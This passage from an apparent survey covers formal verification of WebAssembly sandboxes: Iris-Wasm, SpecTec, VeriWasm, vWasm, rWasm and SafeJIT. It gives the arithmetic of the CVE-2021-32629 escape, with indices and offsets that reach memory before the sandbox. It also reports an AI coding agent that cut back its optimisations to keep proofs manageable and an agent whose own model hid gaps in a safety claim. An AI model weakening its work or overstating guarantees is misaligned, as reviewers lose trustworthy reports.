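The proved interpreter thus got through about 98% as many tests as Wasmi.

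If Wasmtime and a proved interpreter give different results for a module, the bug is very probably in Wasmtime, though it could be in the unproved code around the interpreter, such as the parser. The comparison must also allow for the few cases where the standard permits more than one result, such as a request for more memory, which may succeed on one engine and fail on another.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the modules that the fuzzer generated. A compiler has many rules for particular combinations of instructions, and random modules may never trigger some of them. Existing tools had trouble reaching these rules, so Park, Kim and Yun built RGFuzz, a fuzzer that extracts the rules from Wasmtime's compiler and uses them to guide its tests.

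The oracle also has to support the features under test. In *Fuzzing against verified fork of spec*, Watt (2022) first proposed connecting a verified interpreter to Wasmtime's fuzzer, with every feature added since the first version of Wasm switched off. WasmRef-Isabelle covers Wasm 1.0 and SIMD. A Wasmtime developer has since suggested removing the interpreter, partly because differential fuzzing had found nothing for years and Wasmi now supports as many features. The lack of findings could mean that Wasmtime has few such bugs left or that the fuzzer isn't reaching them.

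### Linking to a hostile module

Modules often import functions from one another, and a host may link one customer's module to someone else's code. According to the standard, a module can reach another module's state only through what the other module exports. Type soundness doesn't establish this, as the faulty load rule showed. In *Iris-Wasm*, Rao, Georges and colleagues (2023) set out to prove this property in Coq for Wasm 1.0.

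Suppose a module stores 42 in its own memory, calls an imported function that an attacker wrote, and then reads the number back. It should still read 42, provided it exports neither the memory nor any function that changes the number. This is hard to prove because the proof has to hold for every function the attacker could have written.

Iris-Wasm uses separation logic, in which code may touch part of the store only if the proof gives it permission. When one function calls another, it hands over some permissions and keeps the rest, and the parts of the store it keeps permission for can't change during the call. This works well if the other function has a specification, but nobody has one for an attacker's code.

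Rao and colleagues therefore derive a general specification from the function's type alone. For each Wasm type, they define what it means for code of that type to be safe when it holds only the permissions it received. They then prove once that all validated code meets this definition. Anyone verifying a module can apply the theorem to any code the module links to, so they need to know only that the attacker's code passes validation.

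Rao and colleagues call the resulting property *robust safety*, which means that unknown code can affect a module only through the functions the module exports. Their main example is a module that implements a stack of integers. It exports a table where clients can put their own functions, and a `map` function that applies one of these to every element. They proved properties of the stack that hold with any client, even though the module runs the client's code during `map`.

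Robust safety doesn't protect a module that exports too much. Any importer can overwrite exported memory, and attackers can exploit a bug in an exported function. The proof also doesn't rule out memory errors inside a module. *AEGIS* (2025) extends Iris-Wasm's method to MSWasm, a variant of Wasm designed to prevent those errors too.

### Generating the standard and the proofs from one source

For years, each rule in the WebAssembly standard was written twice, once in mathematical notation and once in English. The WasmCert teams then translated the mathematics by hand into Isabelle and Coq. A mistake at any step could mean that the proof applied to a slightly different language from the published one, and the proofs also fell behind as Wasm grew.

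SpecTec replaces most of this copying. It is a small language for writing the rules, with a tool that turns them into other forms. Breitner, Gardner and colleagues (2023) proposed generating the formulas, the English text, an interpreter and definitions for proof assistants from a single source. The group that develops Wasm voted to adopt SpecTec in March 2025. Rossberg (2025), in *SpecTec has been adopted*, reports that building SpecTec uncovered numerous bugs in the handwritten English. The generated interpreter passed every applicable test in the official suite.

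Some parts were still handwritten at that point, including the definitions of arithmetic. The interpreter also relied on the older reference interpreter to decode and validate modules, so its test results were evidence only about execution. The translator is also part of the TCB, because an error in it could make the definitions in the proof differ from the published rules. This is still an improvement, since one program is easier to check than thousands of lines copied by hand.

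### How far the proofs reach into Wasm 3.0

In March 2025, the soundness proof based on SpecTec's generated definitions covered only Wasm 1.0. Imperial College London, where researchers develop SpecTec's translation to Rocq (formerly Coq), now lists proofs for 1.0 and 2.0 but not 3.0. No machine-checked soundness proof for all of Wasm 3.0 appears to have been published.

The 3.0 standard states the theorem. WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* extends it to programs that end by throwing an exception, and to structures and arrays that the engine's garbage collector manages. The invariant behind the theorem is longer than before. For instance, no structure may contain itself through fields that can't change, because no program could build one. Each addition could contain the sort of error that Watt found in the original draft.

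64-bit memories change the language much less than garbage collection does. Only the size of the index differs, and a load still either reads bytes inside the memory or traps. The loss of guard regions is a problem for the compiler, not the language. Garbage collection adds new kinds of objects and types that can refer to one another. A host that accepts only modules written with 2.0 features stays within the part of the language that researchers have proved sound.

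### From the language to the machine

All these theorems are about the language's rules, but a processor runs the compiler's output. Chris Fallin, a Cranelift developer, pointed out at the seminar that Ahmed and colleagues organised that once an engine compiles Wasm to native code, the language's guarantees are only as strong as the compiler's.

A rule in the semantics makes the load at index 65,534 trap, but on a real machine the load traps only if the compiler has translated it correctly. If the compiler gets the address wrong, a valid module may read the host's data, even though preservation, progress and robust safety still hold for the language.

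## Can compiled WebAssembly be checked after the compiler has optimised it?

A checker that reads the finished machine code can catch a wrong address whatever caused it. RockSalt and LFI work this way for native code, but they rely on the compiler to put each safety check in a predictable place. Native Client, for example, kept each mask and its jump inside one 32-byte block. Wasm compilers insert their checks before optimising, so a check may end up far from the instruction it protects, or disappear.

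An optimiser is often right to remove a check. If a program uses the same index to read two fields of a record, checking the index before the first read makes a second check redundant, so the optimiser deletes it. A checker will then find no check at the second read. Before accepting the program, it has to establish that every path to that read passes through the first check and that nothing changes the index in between.

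### How VeriWasm labels values

Johnson and colleagues built VeriWasm to check the optimised x86-64 code produced by Lucet, Fastly's WebAssembly compiler at the time. VeriWasm disassembles the module and builds a control-flow graph for each function, which shows the stretches of straight-line code and the possible jumps between them. It rejects the module if it contains any instruction that Lucet never emits, such as a system call. It then analyses each function separately and accepts the module only if every function passes.

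The analysis uses abstract interpretation, which means stepping through a program with labels in place of actual values. For linear memory there are three labels:

- *LinearMemBase* marks a value that is the address where the linear memory starts.
- *Bounded* marks a value below 2^32.
- *Unknown* marks a value that could be anything.

When a function starts, register rdi has the label LinearMemBase, because Lucet always passes the address there, and everything else is Unknown. Here is a shortened version of an example from Johnson and colleagues:

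```
mov eax, eax                  rax becomes Bounded
mov rsi, [rdi + rax + 0x48]   read from linear memory
call bar                      call another function
```

The first line copies eax, the lower 32 bits of rax, onto itself. On x86-64, any write to eax clears the upper 32 bits of rax. If rax held 0x500000010, it now holds 0x10. The result is always below 2^32, so VeriWasm labels it Bounded.

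The second line adds three numbers to get an address. VeriWasm requires one of them to be LinearMemBase and the others to be Bounded. The read must then start in the sandbox's memory or in the guard region after it, by the guard-region arithmetic described earlier. Without the first line, rax would still be Unknown and VeriWasm would reject the module. At the call, VeriWasm checks that rdi still holds the base, because its analysis of `bar` assumes it does.

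The label stays with the value, so the first line could be much earlier in the function and the result would be the same. This lets VeriWasm handle checks that the optimiser has moved. If two paths meet and rax is Bounded on only one of them, VeriWasm can no longer rely on the bound. It also labels values saved on the stack. After a call, it assumes the called function has changed every register, so the code must check values again or reload them from the stack.

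### Four properties of a safe function

Linear memory is one of four things that VeriWasm checks in every function:

1. **Linear memory:** every access falls within the linear memory or its guard region.
2. **Stack:** reads stay within the stack or its guard regions, and writes reach only the current function's own local variables.
3. **Global variables:** every access falls within the region set aside for them.
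4. **Control flow:** jumps go to code that VeriWasm has checked, calls go to the start of a checked function, and each function returns to its caller.

The stack needs its own rule because it holds return addresses, which a program could overwrite to jump anywhere. Code compiled by Lucet always accesses the stack at a fixed distance from the stack pointer, so VeriWasm only has to track how far the pointer has moved since the function began. Suppose a function has moved it down by 24 bytes. VeriWasm allows a write 8 bytes above the pointer, because that is 16 bytes below the starting position, among the function's local variables. It also allows a read 32 bytes above the pointer, which is 8 bytes above the starting position, where the caller leaves extra arguments. It would reject a write there. Before a function returns, the stack pointer must be back where it started, pointing at the return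 address.

Jumps to computed addresses are usually hard to analyse, but Wasm has only one kind, where the program picks a destination from a fixed table. VeriWasm finds the comparison that limits the index, works out how many entries the program can reach, and checks the code each one points to. That code may contain further table jumps, so VeriWasm alternates between disassembling and resolving jumps until it finds nothing new.

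VeriWasm requires a bounds check on the index for calls through a table, but it doesn't check that the function has the type the caller expects. Wasm requires this type check, and Lucet emits code to enforce it. Johnson and colleagues left it out of VeriWasm because recovering types from machine code is difficult and the sandbox doesn't depend on it. A function that receives the wrong arguments still checks its own memory accesses, and if it tries to read arguments that weren't passed, it reads from the stack or hits a guard region. VeriWasm can therefore accept code that breaks Wasm's rules, provided the code stays in the sandbox.

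### Checks in an unexpected order

An early version of VeriWasm rejected safe programs because its labels could not fully handle Lucet's optimiser. To call a function through a table, the code normally checks the index, multiplies it by 16 to find the entry's position, and loads the function's address from there. Lucet's optimiser often swaps the first two steps. With a table of ten entries and an index of 500, the code would compute a position of 8,000, far past the end of the table, before checking the index. This is harmless if the check still comes before the load, but the early version accepted a position only if it came from an index that the code had already checked.

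Johnson and colleagues added labels that depend on another value, so the position is now labelled "valid if the index in rdx is valid". VeriWasm relabels the position as valid once the code checks rdx, and rejects the module if the code uses the position before then. The index may also have copies in other registers or on the stack, so VeriWasm records which instructions could have produced each value. Two places with the same record must hold the same value, so a check on one counts for both.

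### What the theorem says

The soundness proof for this analysis, written in Coq, covers programs in w64. Johnson and colleagues designed this language of nineteen instructions to represent Lucet's output. One w64 instruction can stand for several x86-64 instructions. For example, `CallCheck` represents the whole bounds check on a table call, which takes about eight x86-64 instructions.

The semantics of w64 has no rule for an action that would break the sandbox, so a program that attempts one gets stuck. The theorem is:

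> If the analysis accepts a program, the program can take another step from any state reachable from the start of any of its functions.

An accepted program never gets stuck, so it never breaks the sandbox. Wasm's type soundness theorem is similar, but it left open whether the language's rules were themselves safe. Safety in w64 is defined by omitting rules for unsafe operations, so the theorem covers it directly.

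The attempt to prove the theorem exposed four checks that early versions of VeriWasm had left out:

- It did not confirm that rdi held the base of linear memory before each call, although it assumed this at the start of every function.
- It trusted certain registers to keep their values across a call, because x86-64 convention says that functions must restore them. A hostile function can ignore the convention.
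- It put no limit on how far a function could read into its caller's part of the stack. The limit has to be 8 KiB, the size of the guard region there.
- It let a function extend the stack by more than 4 KiB at once, which could carry the stack pointer past the guard region at the other end. Lucet inserts a test before any such extension, and VeriWasm now requires it.

Each omission made the checker unsound, and Johnson and colleagues had missed them despite testing the analysis heavily.

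The theorem begins at w64, so the TCB includes several unproved earlier steps: disassembly by the existing program Yaxpeax, construction of the control-flow graph, and translation from x86-64 to w64. The proof covers a Coq version of the analysis, not VeriWasm's roughly 3,000 lines of Rust. RockSalt had a similar gap between its proved checker and its C code, but its proof covered the decoding of x86 instructions. VeriWasm also does not check the runtime.

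### Results on real modules

Johnson and colleagues tested VeriWasm on eleven known bugs from Lucet and older sandboxes, including Native Client. In one, Lucet's optimiser had moved the bounds check for a jump table to after the lookup. In another, a checker let a program jump to an address that had been checked only for memory access. VeriWasm caught all eleven, though the researchers had to rewrite some of the bugs to fit Lucet.

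The group also wanted to know whether VeriWasm would reject harmless programs. They ran it on 119 modules:

| Source | Modules | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly customers' programs | 103 | 1 to 184 seconds each |
| SPEC CPU 2006 benchmarks | 13 | 7 to 19 seconds each |
| Libraries used in Firefox | 2 | 0.1 and 8 seconds |
| Lucet's own benchmarks | 1 | 78 seconds |

VeriWasm accepted all of them. Other researchers can repeat only part of this test because the project's public repository, PLSysSec's *VeriWasm*, omits Fastly's confidential modules and the proprietary SPEC programs.

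Johnson and colleagues report a median checking time of 1.7 seconds per real module and a mean of 8.6 seconds. The mean is higher because a few large functions take most of the time. In Lucet's benchmarks, one function with a 4,096-way switch took 71 of the 78 seconds. These speeds suit a company that compiles modules in advance, but not a browser that compiles code as a page loads.

The group generated over 22 million random programs, compiled them with Lucet and ran VeriWasm on the results. They found no bugs in the version of Lucet they tested. Early runs turned up safe programs that VeriWasm wrongly rejected, and the group used these to improve it.

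### CVE-2021-32629

In 2021 Fastly found a bug in Cranelift, the compiler that generated machine code for both Lucet and Wasmtime. The bug could let a module escape its sandbox, and VeriWasm did not catch it. Fastly's *Defense in depth* describes how three reasonable decisions in the compiler combined to cause the bug.

The first concerned how to store an index. A linear-memory index has 32 bits, and Cranelift kept it in the lower half of a 64-bit register without guaranteeing what was in the upper half. The code therefore had to zero-extend the index (fill the upper half with zeros) before adding it to the base address.

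The second was a Cranelift optimisation that dropped the separate zero-extension when the instruction producing the index had already cleared the upper half of the register. Many 32-bit x86-64 instructions clear it, just as `mov eax, eax` does.

The third came from the register allocator, the part of the compiler that decides which values to keep in registers. When it ran out of registers, it moved some values to the stack and reloaded them later. It had a record that the index was a 32-bit value, so it preserved only those 32 bits. It then reloaded them with an instruction that sign-extends, filling the upper half with copies of the top bit. If the top bit was 1, a large positive index became a negative number:

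```
index                        0xFFFFFFF0
zero-extended (correct)      0x00000000FFFFFFF0 = 4,294,967,280
sign-extended (the bug)      0xFFFFFFFFFFFFFFF0 = −16
```

The access then landed 16 bytes before the start of linear memory, where Lucet stored the pointer to the module's global variables. VeriWasm allows a module's accesses to global variables on the assumption that this pointer is intact, so a module that could change the pointer could redirect those accesses.

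According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2021-32629*, a program could access addresses up to 2 GiB before the start of its linear memory, and an attacker might be able to exploit this in both runtimes. Fastly kept linear memories more than 4 GiB apart, so a module could not directly reach another customer's linear memory. But it could reach the stack and global variables of the preceding sandbox in memory, as well as data that the runtime relied on. Fastly's engineers built a working exploit to confirm the danger.

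A second, harmless bug made the attack harder. Fastly's software had read a setting of "4GB" as 4,000,000,000 bytes instead of 2^32, so the compiled code still compared each index with that lower limit. The index in the earlier example would fail this check, but an attacker could choose a smaller index and add a large constant offset in the instruction. For example, the index 0xEE000000 is below the limit, but sign extension turns it into −301,989,888. Adding an offset of 301,989,872 gives an address 16 bytes before the start of the memory.

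Fastly discovered the problem when an engineer noticed unexplained crashes in the logs. The crashes came from a module by Javier Cabrera Arteaga, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology who was using the service for security research by arrangement. Fastly patched its servers and scanned every module that customers had uploaded while the bug was present. An attack needed an unusually large offset, and no module contained one in the dangerous range. GitHub's *Memory access due to code generation flaw in Cranelift module* (2021) identifies the affected release as Cranelift 0.73.0, which was the first to use the new x86-64 code generator by default, and lists fixes in 0.73.1 and 0.74.

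### Why VeriWasm missed it

Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm missed the bug because its specification modelled signedness incorrectly. Their source is private correspondence with VeriWasm's developers.

The published design of w64 suggests how this could have happened. Its only instruction for reading a value from the stack doesn't specify whether the read fills the upper half of the register with zeros or with copies of the value's top bit. The index was below 2^32 when the code saved it, so VeriWasm would have labelled its place on the stack Bounded. If VeriWasm treated the reload as a plain copy, it would have labelled the register Bounded too, even though the register could now hold a negative number, and would then have accepted the access.

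In that case the theorem would still be true, since a w64 program that copies a bounded value does get a bounded value. The mistake would be the unproved claim that the w64 program behaves like the x86-64 one. Random testing with VeriWasm could not have revealed the mistake either. If a random program had triggered the compiler bug, VeriWasm would probably have accepted it, and the group would have counted it as a success. A comparison with a real processor, like the one Morrisett and colleagues made for RockSalt's model, would have had a better chance of revealing the mistake.

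Wasmtime's 2 GiB guard region in front of each memory stops such an access without any analysis.

*Retrofitting fast and secure sandboxing in real systems* (Narayan, 2022) describes VeriZero, an extension of VeriWasm that also checks how compiled functions treat the host's registers and stack. VeriZero found all nine bugs that the researchers planted, and they were adding it to Lucet at the time. Narayan also repeats the VeriWasm paper's claim that VeriWasm cannot classify an unsafe program as safe. CVE-2021-32629 showed that this claim holds only for programs that w64 represents correctly.

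### Having the compiler explain itself

VeriWasm has to infer why the optimised code is safe, so it depends on the details of Lucet's output. In proof-carrying code, which Necula introduced in the 1990s, the producer supplies a proof of safety with the code. The host only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

In late 2023 Cranelift's developers built an experimental system for checking compiled code. According to Wasmtime's *pcc.rs*, the source file that defined it, the compiler attached facts to values. A typical fact was that an index lay between 0 and 2^32 − 1, and others described which addresses around a pointer were valid memory. After Cranelift had turned its intermediate code into machine instructions, the checker went through them to confirm that each fact still followed from the earlier ones and that every marked memory access was within bounds.

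This approach still needs a trusted starting point. The part of Wasmtime that generated the intermediate code also supplied basic facts, such as how much memory was accessible. The checker tested only whether everything else was consistent with those facts. If Wasmtime had supplied the wrong memory size, the checker would have accepted accesses up to that size.

In November 2023, Chris Fallin, who led the work, submitted a change meant to cover every way Wasmtime checks accesses to linear memory on both x86-64 and ARM64. For methods that rely on guard regions, the facts are fixed numeric ranges, much like VeriWasm's Bounded label. Other methods compare the index with the memory's current size, which can change as the program runs, so a fact about the index has to be symbolic, for example that it is less than the current size.

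GitHub's *Proof-carrying code*, a later proposal to change the symbolic facts, explains that each value could have at most one range, either fixed or symbolic. One range was enough for the developers' test cases, but not once the optimiser began combining separate memory accesses.

In *PCC* (2026), Fallin proposed removing the feature. He explained that it had basically worked for memories with fixed bounds but never for memories whose size the code must look up. He had to move to other work before finishing it or adding it to Wasmtime's fuzzing. Other developers kept adding lowering rules and optimisations without updating the facts, and the feature gradually stopped working. The developers removed it on 31 March 2026.

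The aim was to remove Cranelift's optimiser and lowering rules from the trusted code. Fallin still thinks this is possible and has ideas for a new version, but would want it to handle every memory configuration before it goes back into Cranelift, including the 64-bit memories of Wasm 3.0, which need explicit bounds checks. Wasmtime currently has neither tool to check its compiled code, because VeriWasm was built for Lucet, which has been retired.

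## Can a compiler be proved to emit only sandboxed code?

VeriWasm analyses compiled code to determine whether an optimiser has broken a safety check. If a compiler instead adds the checks in a step with its own proof, one theorem covers every program it produces, so the host doesn't need to examine each one. Researchers first tried this with CompCert, the verified C compiler, and later with Wasm.

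### Masking inside CompCert

CompCert translates C through a series of intermediate languages. Cminor, a stripped-down form of C, is the last one that is the same for every processor. *Portable Software Fault Isolation* (Kroll, Stewart and Appel, 2014) inserted masks into Cminor programs and used CompCert's existing back end to compile the result for x86, ARM or PowerPC.

Their argument relies on CompCert's correctness theorem. If a Cminor program has a defined meaning, the assembly code behaves in the same way. Two facts about the masked program are therefore enough:

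1. Every read and write falls within the sandbox.
2. The program never does anything that Cminor leaves undefined.

The second fact is essential because the theorem doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour. CompCert could compile such a program into code that escapes the sandbox, even if the program contains masks. Kroll and colleagues set out to rewrite every operation that might be undefined. The division `a / b`, for example, becomes "`a / b` if `b` is not zero, otherwise 0".

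In CompCert, a pointer is a pair (b, δ), where b names a block of memory and δ is an offset within it. Because a pointer has no numerical address, masking it with AND and OR is undefined, which breaks the second requirement. Kroll and colleagues avoided this by treating the mask as an external function and assuming that it always returns an address in the sandbox. They proved the first fact in Coq, but proved the second and the final theorem about assembly code only on paper.

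CompCertSfi, a compiler from 2019, has a complete Coq proof. It keeps every address as an ordinary integer and makes a pointer only at the moment of access. For a sandbox of 2^k bytes that starts at the pointer `sb`, the integer A becomes:

```
sb + (A AND (2^k − 1))
```

The AND of two integers is always defined and here gives an offset from 0 to 2^k − 1. Adding that offset to a pointer is also defined, so the result always points into the sandbox. The compiler replaces function pointers with indices into tables, one for each function type, and pads each table to a power of two so that a mask can keep the index in range. The developers proved that a transformed program never reaches an undefined state, so CompCert's theorem extends the memory guarantee to the assembly code.

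Kroll and colleagues measured average slowdowns of 21.7% on x86 and 16.8% on ARM relative to unmodified CompCert. They used a stand-in mask that should slow the code as much as a real one, because they had not built the runtime. CompCertSfi's slowdown was below 25% on all but two benchmarks, and the worst was 82%.

### How vWasm divides the work

Many languages compile to Wasm, so a proved compiler from Wasm can sandbox programs written in any of them. Bosamiya and colleagues wrote vWasm, which compiles Wasm to x86-64, in F*. It has three stages:

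- The **front end** translates Wasm into an intermediate language, assigns registers and makes a few simple optimisations. It has no proof.
- The **sandboxing pass** adds the safety checks. This is the part with a proof.
- The **printer** writes the result out as assembly code, almost one instruction at a time. It has no proof either, and the guarantee depends on it.

The checks go in after the optimisations, so no optimisation can move or delete one.

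The theorem uses a model of the x86-64 instructions that vWasm emits. Each state s in the model has a field called ok, which equals AllOk until the program does something forbidden, such as accessing memory outside its allotment. Suppose the pass turns the intermediate code c into c′, and write run(n, c′, s) for the state after c′ has run for n steps from s. In slightly simplified form, the theorem is:

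> If s.ok = AllOk, the sandbox has a reasonable size, and execution starts at a valid place in the code, then run(n, c′, s).ok = AllOk for every n.

The input c can be any intermediate code, and the statement does not refer to Wasm. So a front end that confused addition with subtraction would produce the wrong program, but the sandboxing pass would still confine it. Bosamiya and colleagues tested vWasm with random programs and found more than 15 bugs that produced wrong results, none of which threatened the sandbox.

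Register allocation also comes before the sandboxing pass, so a mistake like the one behind CVE-2021-32629 should only produce a wrong index, which the pass would bring back into range.

The proof is by induction. As with RockSalt's masked jumps, a check and the instruction it protects are separate steps, so Bosamiya and colleagues treat the two as a group. They prove that a program can enter a group only at its start and leave only at its end, and that no group changes AllOk to anything else. This was harder to prove for returns, jump tables and calls through a table, because their destinations depend on values computed as the program runs.

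### An out-of-bounds index does not trap

vWasm departs from the WebAssembly standard by usually masking an out-of-bounds index instead of making the program trap. Suppose a program in a 64 KiB sandbox writes to index 70,000:

```
70,000             = 0x11170
0x11170 AND 0xFFFF = 0x01170 = 4,464
```

The write goes to index 4,464 and overwrites whatever the program had stored there, and the program keeps running. It has corrupted only its own memory. Valid programs are unaffected, but a buggy one may then give the host a wrong answer when it should have stopped.

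The theorems about the Wasm language assume that such a program traps, so they don't automatically apply to code from vWasm. Bosamiya and colleagues chose masking because it simplified the sandboxing, and they say that vWasm could be changed to stop the program instead. The change would probably slow programs only slightly, because in their measurements with fixed-size memory, which vWasm uses, a read protected by a comparison took about as long as one protected by a mask.

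### Borrowing Rust's guarantee

Bosamiya and colleagues' second compiler, rWasm, contains no proof. It translates Wasm into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Rust code can bypass these protections only where it is marked `unsafe`, and rWasm's output begins with a declaration that forbids such code. The ordinary Rust compiler then compiles this output to machine code.

Linear memory becomes a resizable Rust array, and an access past its end stops the program, as the standard requires. The generated Rust is clumsy, but the Rust compiler optimises it well. In one example, it replaced a Wasm loop that adds up the integers from 1 to a with the formula a(a + 1)/2.

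rWasm's safety argument has two steps. The first is that the generated program contains no unsafe code, which the Rust compiler checks every time. The second is that compiled Rust without unsafe code never accesses memory it shouldn't, but nobody has proved this for the real compiler. In an article for USENIX, Bosamiya and colleagues call safe Rust "battle-tested to be memory safe, even if not (yet) proven to be so".

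vWasm's theorem is about the instructions that the processor will execute, apart from the last step of printing and assembling them. The argument for rWasm is about Rust source code, and a large optimising compiler still has to translate that source. If this compiler made a mistake like Cranelift's sign extension, a program could escape even though its Rust source was safe. Kroll and colleagues make a related point about ordinary compilers, which their developers rarely build to withstand input from an attacker. "Proved" is therefore too strong for rWasm. It is as safe as the Rust compiler, which many people use and whose developers treat holes in its memory safety as security bugs.

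The two compilers depend on almost entirely different things:

| | vWasm | rWasm |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that must be correct | F*, the SMT solver Z3 and OCaml | The Rust compiler |
| Definition of safety | A model of x86-64 (about 2,070 lines) and the theorem's wording | Rust's rules for safe code |
| Other trusted code | The printer (about 1,460 lines) and an assembler | Rust's memory-allocation library |
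| Unproved code that may contain bugs | The front end | All of rWasm |

Both also rely on the host to offer only safe functions.

### How fast the code runs

Bosamiya and colleagues measured both compilers on PolyBench-C, a set of thirty numerical programs. They compared them with the Wasm systems available in 2022:

| Compiler | Compared with interpreters | Compared with optimising compilers |
|---|---|---|
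| vWasm | 2 to 3 times faster on average | 3.5 to 7.5 times slower |
| rWasm | Faster | 3% to 26% slower than wasm2c, WAMR and Wasmtime |

WAVM, the fastest system, was almost twice as fast as rWasm on average, but rWasm was more than twice as fast on some of the longer programs.

Almost all of the slowdown in vWasm's compiled code comes from the simple front end, which developers could improve without touching the proof. The safety checks contribute little, since turning off the sandboxing pass changed the code's running time by only 0.2%. If the code around the checks ran five times faster and the checks themselves took the same time as now, their share of the running time would rise only to about 1%.

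Compiling a benchmark took 16 seconds on average with vWasm and 137 seconds with rWasm. Most of vWasm's time went to the assembler, and nearly all of rWasm's to the Rust compiler. A two-minute delay rules out rWasm for web pages, but it could be acceptable on a server that compiles a program once and runs it many times.

The group also tried a realistic attack. They sandboxed an old version of netpbm, an image library with a known buffer overflow, and gave it an image that exploits the bug. The unsandboxed version crashed in a state that the attacker controlled. Both sandboxed versions stopped the module and returned control to the host program. On a normal image, the conversion took 1.3 times as long as native code with rWasm and 3.8 times as long with vWasm.

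### Prove the compiler or check its output?

One argument for verifying the compiler rather than its output is that each type of processor needs its own checker. Kroll and colleagues estimate that RockSalt, which handles only 32-bit x86, has about 15,000 lines of specification and proof. Their own method covers three types of processor with a single analysis of Cminor, because CompCert's developers had already done the remaining proofs. vWasm still supports only x86-64. Few of its proofs depend on that processor, but Bosamiya and colleagues expect adding another to take substantial work.

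Some checkers need less effort for each processor. For LFI's proof, Sotoudeh and Yedidia wrote only about 20 lines of logic by hand to state the invariant. They expect the same method to work on RISC-V, another processor design with regular instructions.

Because vWasm's designers controlled what their compiler emits, they had to model only a small part of x86-64. VeriWasm's designers had to model another team's optimised output, and they missed CVE-2021-32629 because of a mistake about signed numbers. vWasm's smaller model leaves less room for error, but Bosamiya and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong specification would undermine either approach.

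The main reply is that a checker can keep working when the compiler changes. LLVM's developers can add an optimisation without changing LFI's checker or its proof, so LFI benefits from a mature compiler. VeriWasm lacked this advantage because it was tied to Lucet. A checker can remain useful after its original compiler is gone only if other compilers can follow its rules.

vWasm has some of the same flexibility, since only changes to the sandboxing pass require new proofs. It is closer to a checker in this respect than to CompCert, where every stage needs a proof or has to be trusted. The difference is that a checker rejects unsafe code, while vWasm's pass makes it safe.

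A checker also lets a host accept machine code from anyone. With Kroll and colleagues' method, users must compile the program themselves or trust someone else to compile and sign it. This is a serious drawback for native plugins, but not for Wasm, which hosts usually compile anyway.

*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) compares the two approaches on the same tasks. An AI coding agent added three standard optimisations to a compiler, once with a full proof and once with a certificate that the compiler produced on each run for a checker to examine. The full proofs took about ten times as much work and made the compiler worse, because the agent chose less efficient algorithms and repeatedly reduced what the optimisations did to keep the proofs manageable. The main drawback of certificates was that checking them took longer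 than optimising the code. Both versions addressed correctness, so the tenfold difference in work may not apply to sandbox safety.

### Work since vWasm

No proved compiler from Wasm to machine code appears to have reached production. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) calls the verification of Wasm compilers an open question and notes that industrial ones are designed mainly for performance. Research on C has continued with *SECOMP* (2024), on secure compilation of programs divided into compartments.

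Hardware can also enforce the sandbox. CHERI is a processor design in which each pointer carries the limits of the memory it may access, and the processor enforces them. This adds a second barrier if the compiler makes a mistake, but it doesn't prove anything about the compiler. In February 2023, the group behind VeriWasm started a CHERI version of rWasm. The project's public repository, PLSysSec's *rWasm* (2023), has not changed since May 2023 and still has the original rWasm's description. Other developers have adapted WAMR to CHERI.

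*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) presents the most ambitious recent proof, for a small JavaScript engine that compiles programs as they run. AI agents wrote the engine and its proof in four weeks under one researcher's guidance. The proof shows that the finished executable never crashes, whatever program it receives. It covers the bytes of the executable, so it doesn't depend on the C compiler, assembler or linker that produced them, whereas vWasm's proof relies on equivalent tools.

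The proof has two layers. The first shows that a model of the compiler, written in Lean, emits safe code for every valid input. The second shows that the compiler in the executable emits exactly the code the model would. RockSalt had no proof of the second kind for its hand-translated C.

SafeJIT's theorem rules out access to unmapped memory, but it is not quite a sandbox theorem, because a write to the wrong object in the engine's own memory would not count as a crash. Ebner's proof excludes such writes in its intermediate steps, but the final theorem doesn't include this guarantee. A similar theorem for Wasm would have to specify which parts of the process's memory each module may use.

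The agent that wrote the proofs also wrote the project's model of how Linux behaves, and made two mistakes in it. These hid that the engine never checked whether the processor had discarded old copies of its instructions, and that it assumed addresses would be smaller than Linux guarantees. The mistakes were discovered when Ebner asked a different agent how strong the safety claim was.

Ebner argues that proofs about finished executables don't remove the need to prove compilers. An engine that compiles code as it runs contains a compiler, whose output doesn't exist yet when the proof is done. This applies to Wasm in browsers too. V8, Chrome's engine, uses earlier calls to guess which function a call through a table will reach, and compiles code for that case. If the guess is wrong, it has to switch safely to other code. SafeJIT's proof covers guesses about types in JavaScript, but its compiler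 lacks the advanced optimising stage where most bugs in production engines occur.

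## Can a production compiler be verified one translation rule at a time?

Bosamiya and colleagues were writing a new compiler, so they could design vWasm around its proof. Wasmtime's developers already had Cranelift, a compiler with about 200,000 lines of code. In *Full-Stack Correctness in Wasm*, Fallin (2025) ruled out rewriting it for verification or giving up much speed to make proofs easier. Fallin also estimated that a full proof by hand would take one engineer roughly a century, which was too much for a small team. The developers instead worked with academic researchers to thoroughly verify one part of the compiler, instruction selection, where bugs are more common.

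### Cranelift's pipeline and its rules

Wasmtime and Cranelift compile a Wasm function in five stages:

1. Wasmtime translates the Wasm code into CLIF, Cranelift's intermediate language, and adds the sandbox checks.
2. The optimiser rewrites the CLIF code to make it faster.
3. Instruction selection, or lowering, turns CLIF operations into machine instructions.
4. The register allocator decides which register holds each value.
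5. The assembler encodes the instructions as bytes.

By the third stage, the sandbox checks look like any other arithmetic. Fallin gives an example of a read from linear memory, where v0 is the base address and v1 is the program's 32-bit index:

```
v2 = uextend.i64 v1      zero-extend the index to 64 bits
v3 = iadd.i64 v0, v2     add the base address
v4 = load.i32 v3+8       read four bytes at a constant offset of 8
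```

Nothing marks the first line as a safety check. If the compiler translates it wrongly, the program may be able to escape.

Cranelift's developers used to write the translation as ordinary Rust code. In 2021 they introduced ISLE, a small language for lowering rules. A simplified rule for addition looks like this:

```
(rule (lower (iadd ty x y))
      (isa_add ty x y))
```

The first line is a pattern and the second is its replacement. Wherever the compiler finds a CLIF addition of two values x and y of type ty, it emits the processor's add instruction. A separate program turns all the rules into Rust code, which becomes part of Cranelift.

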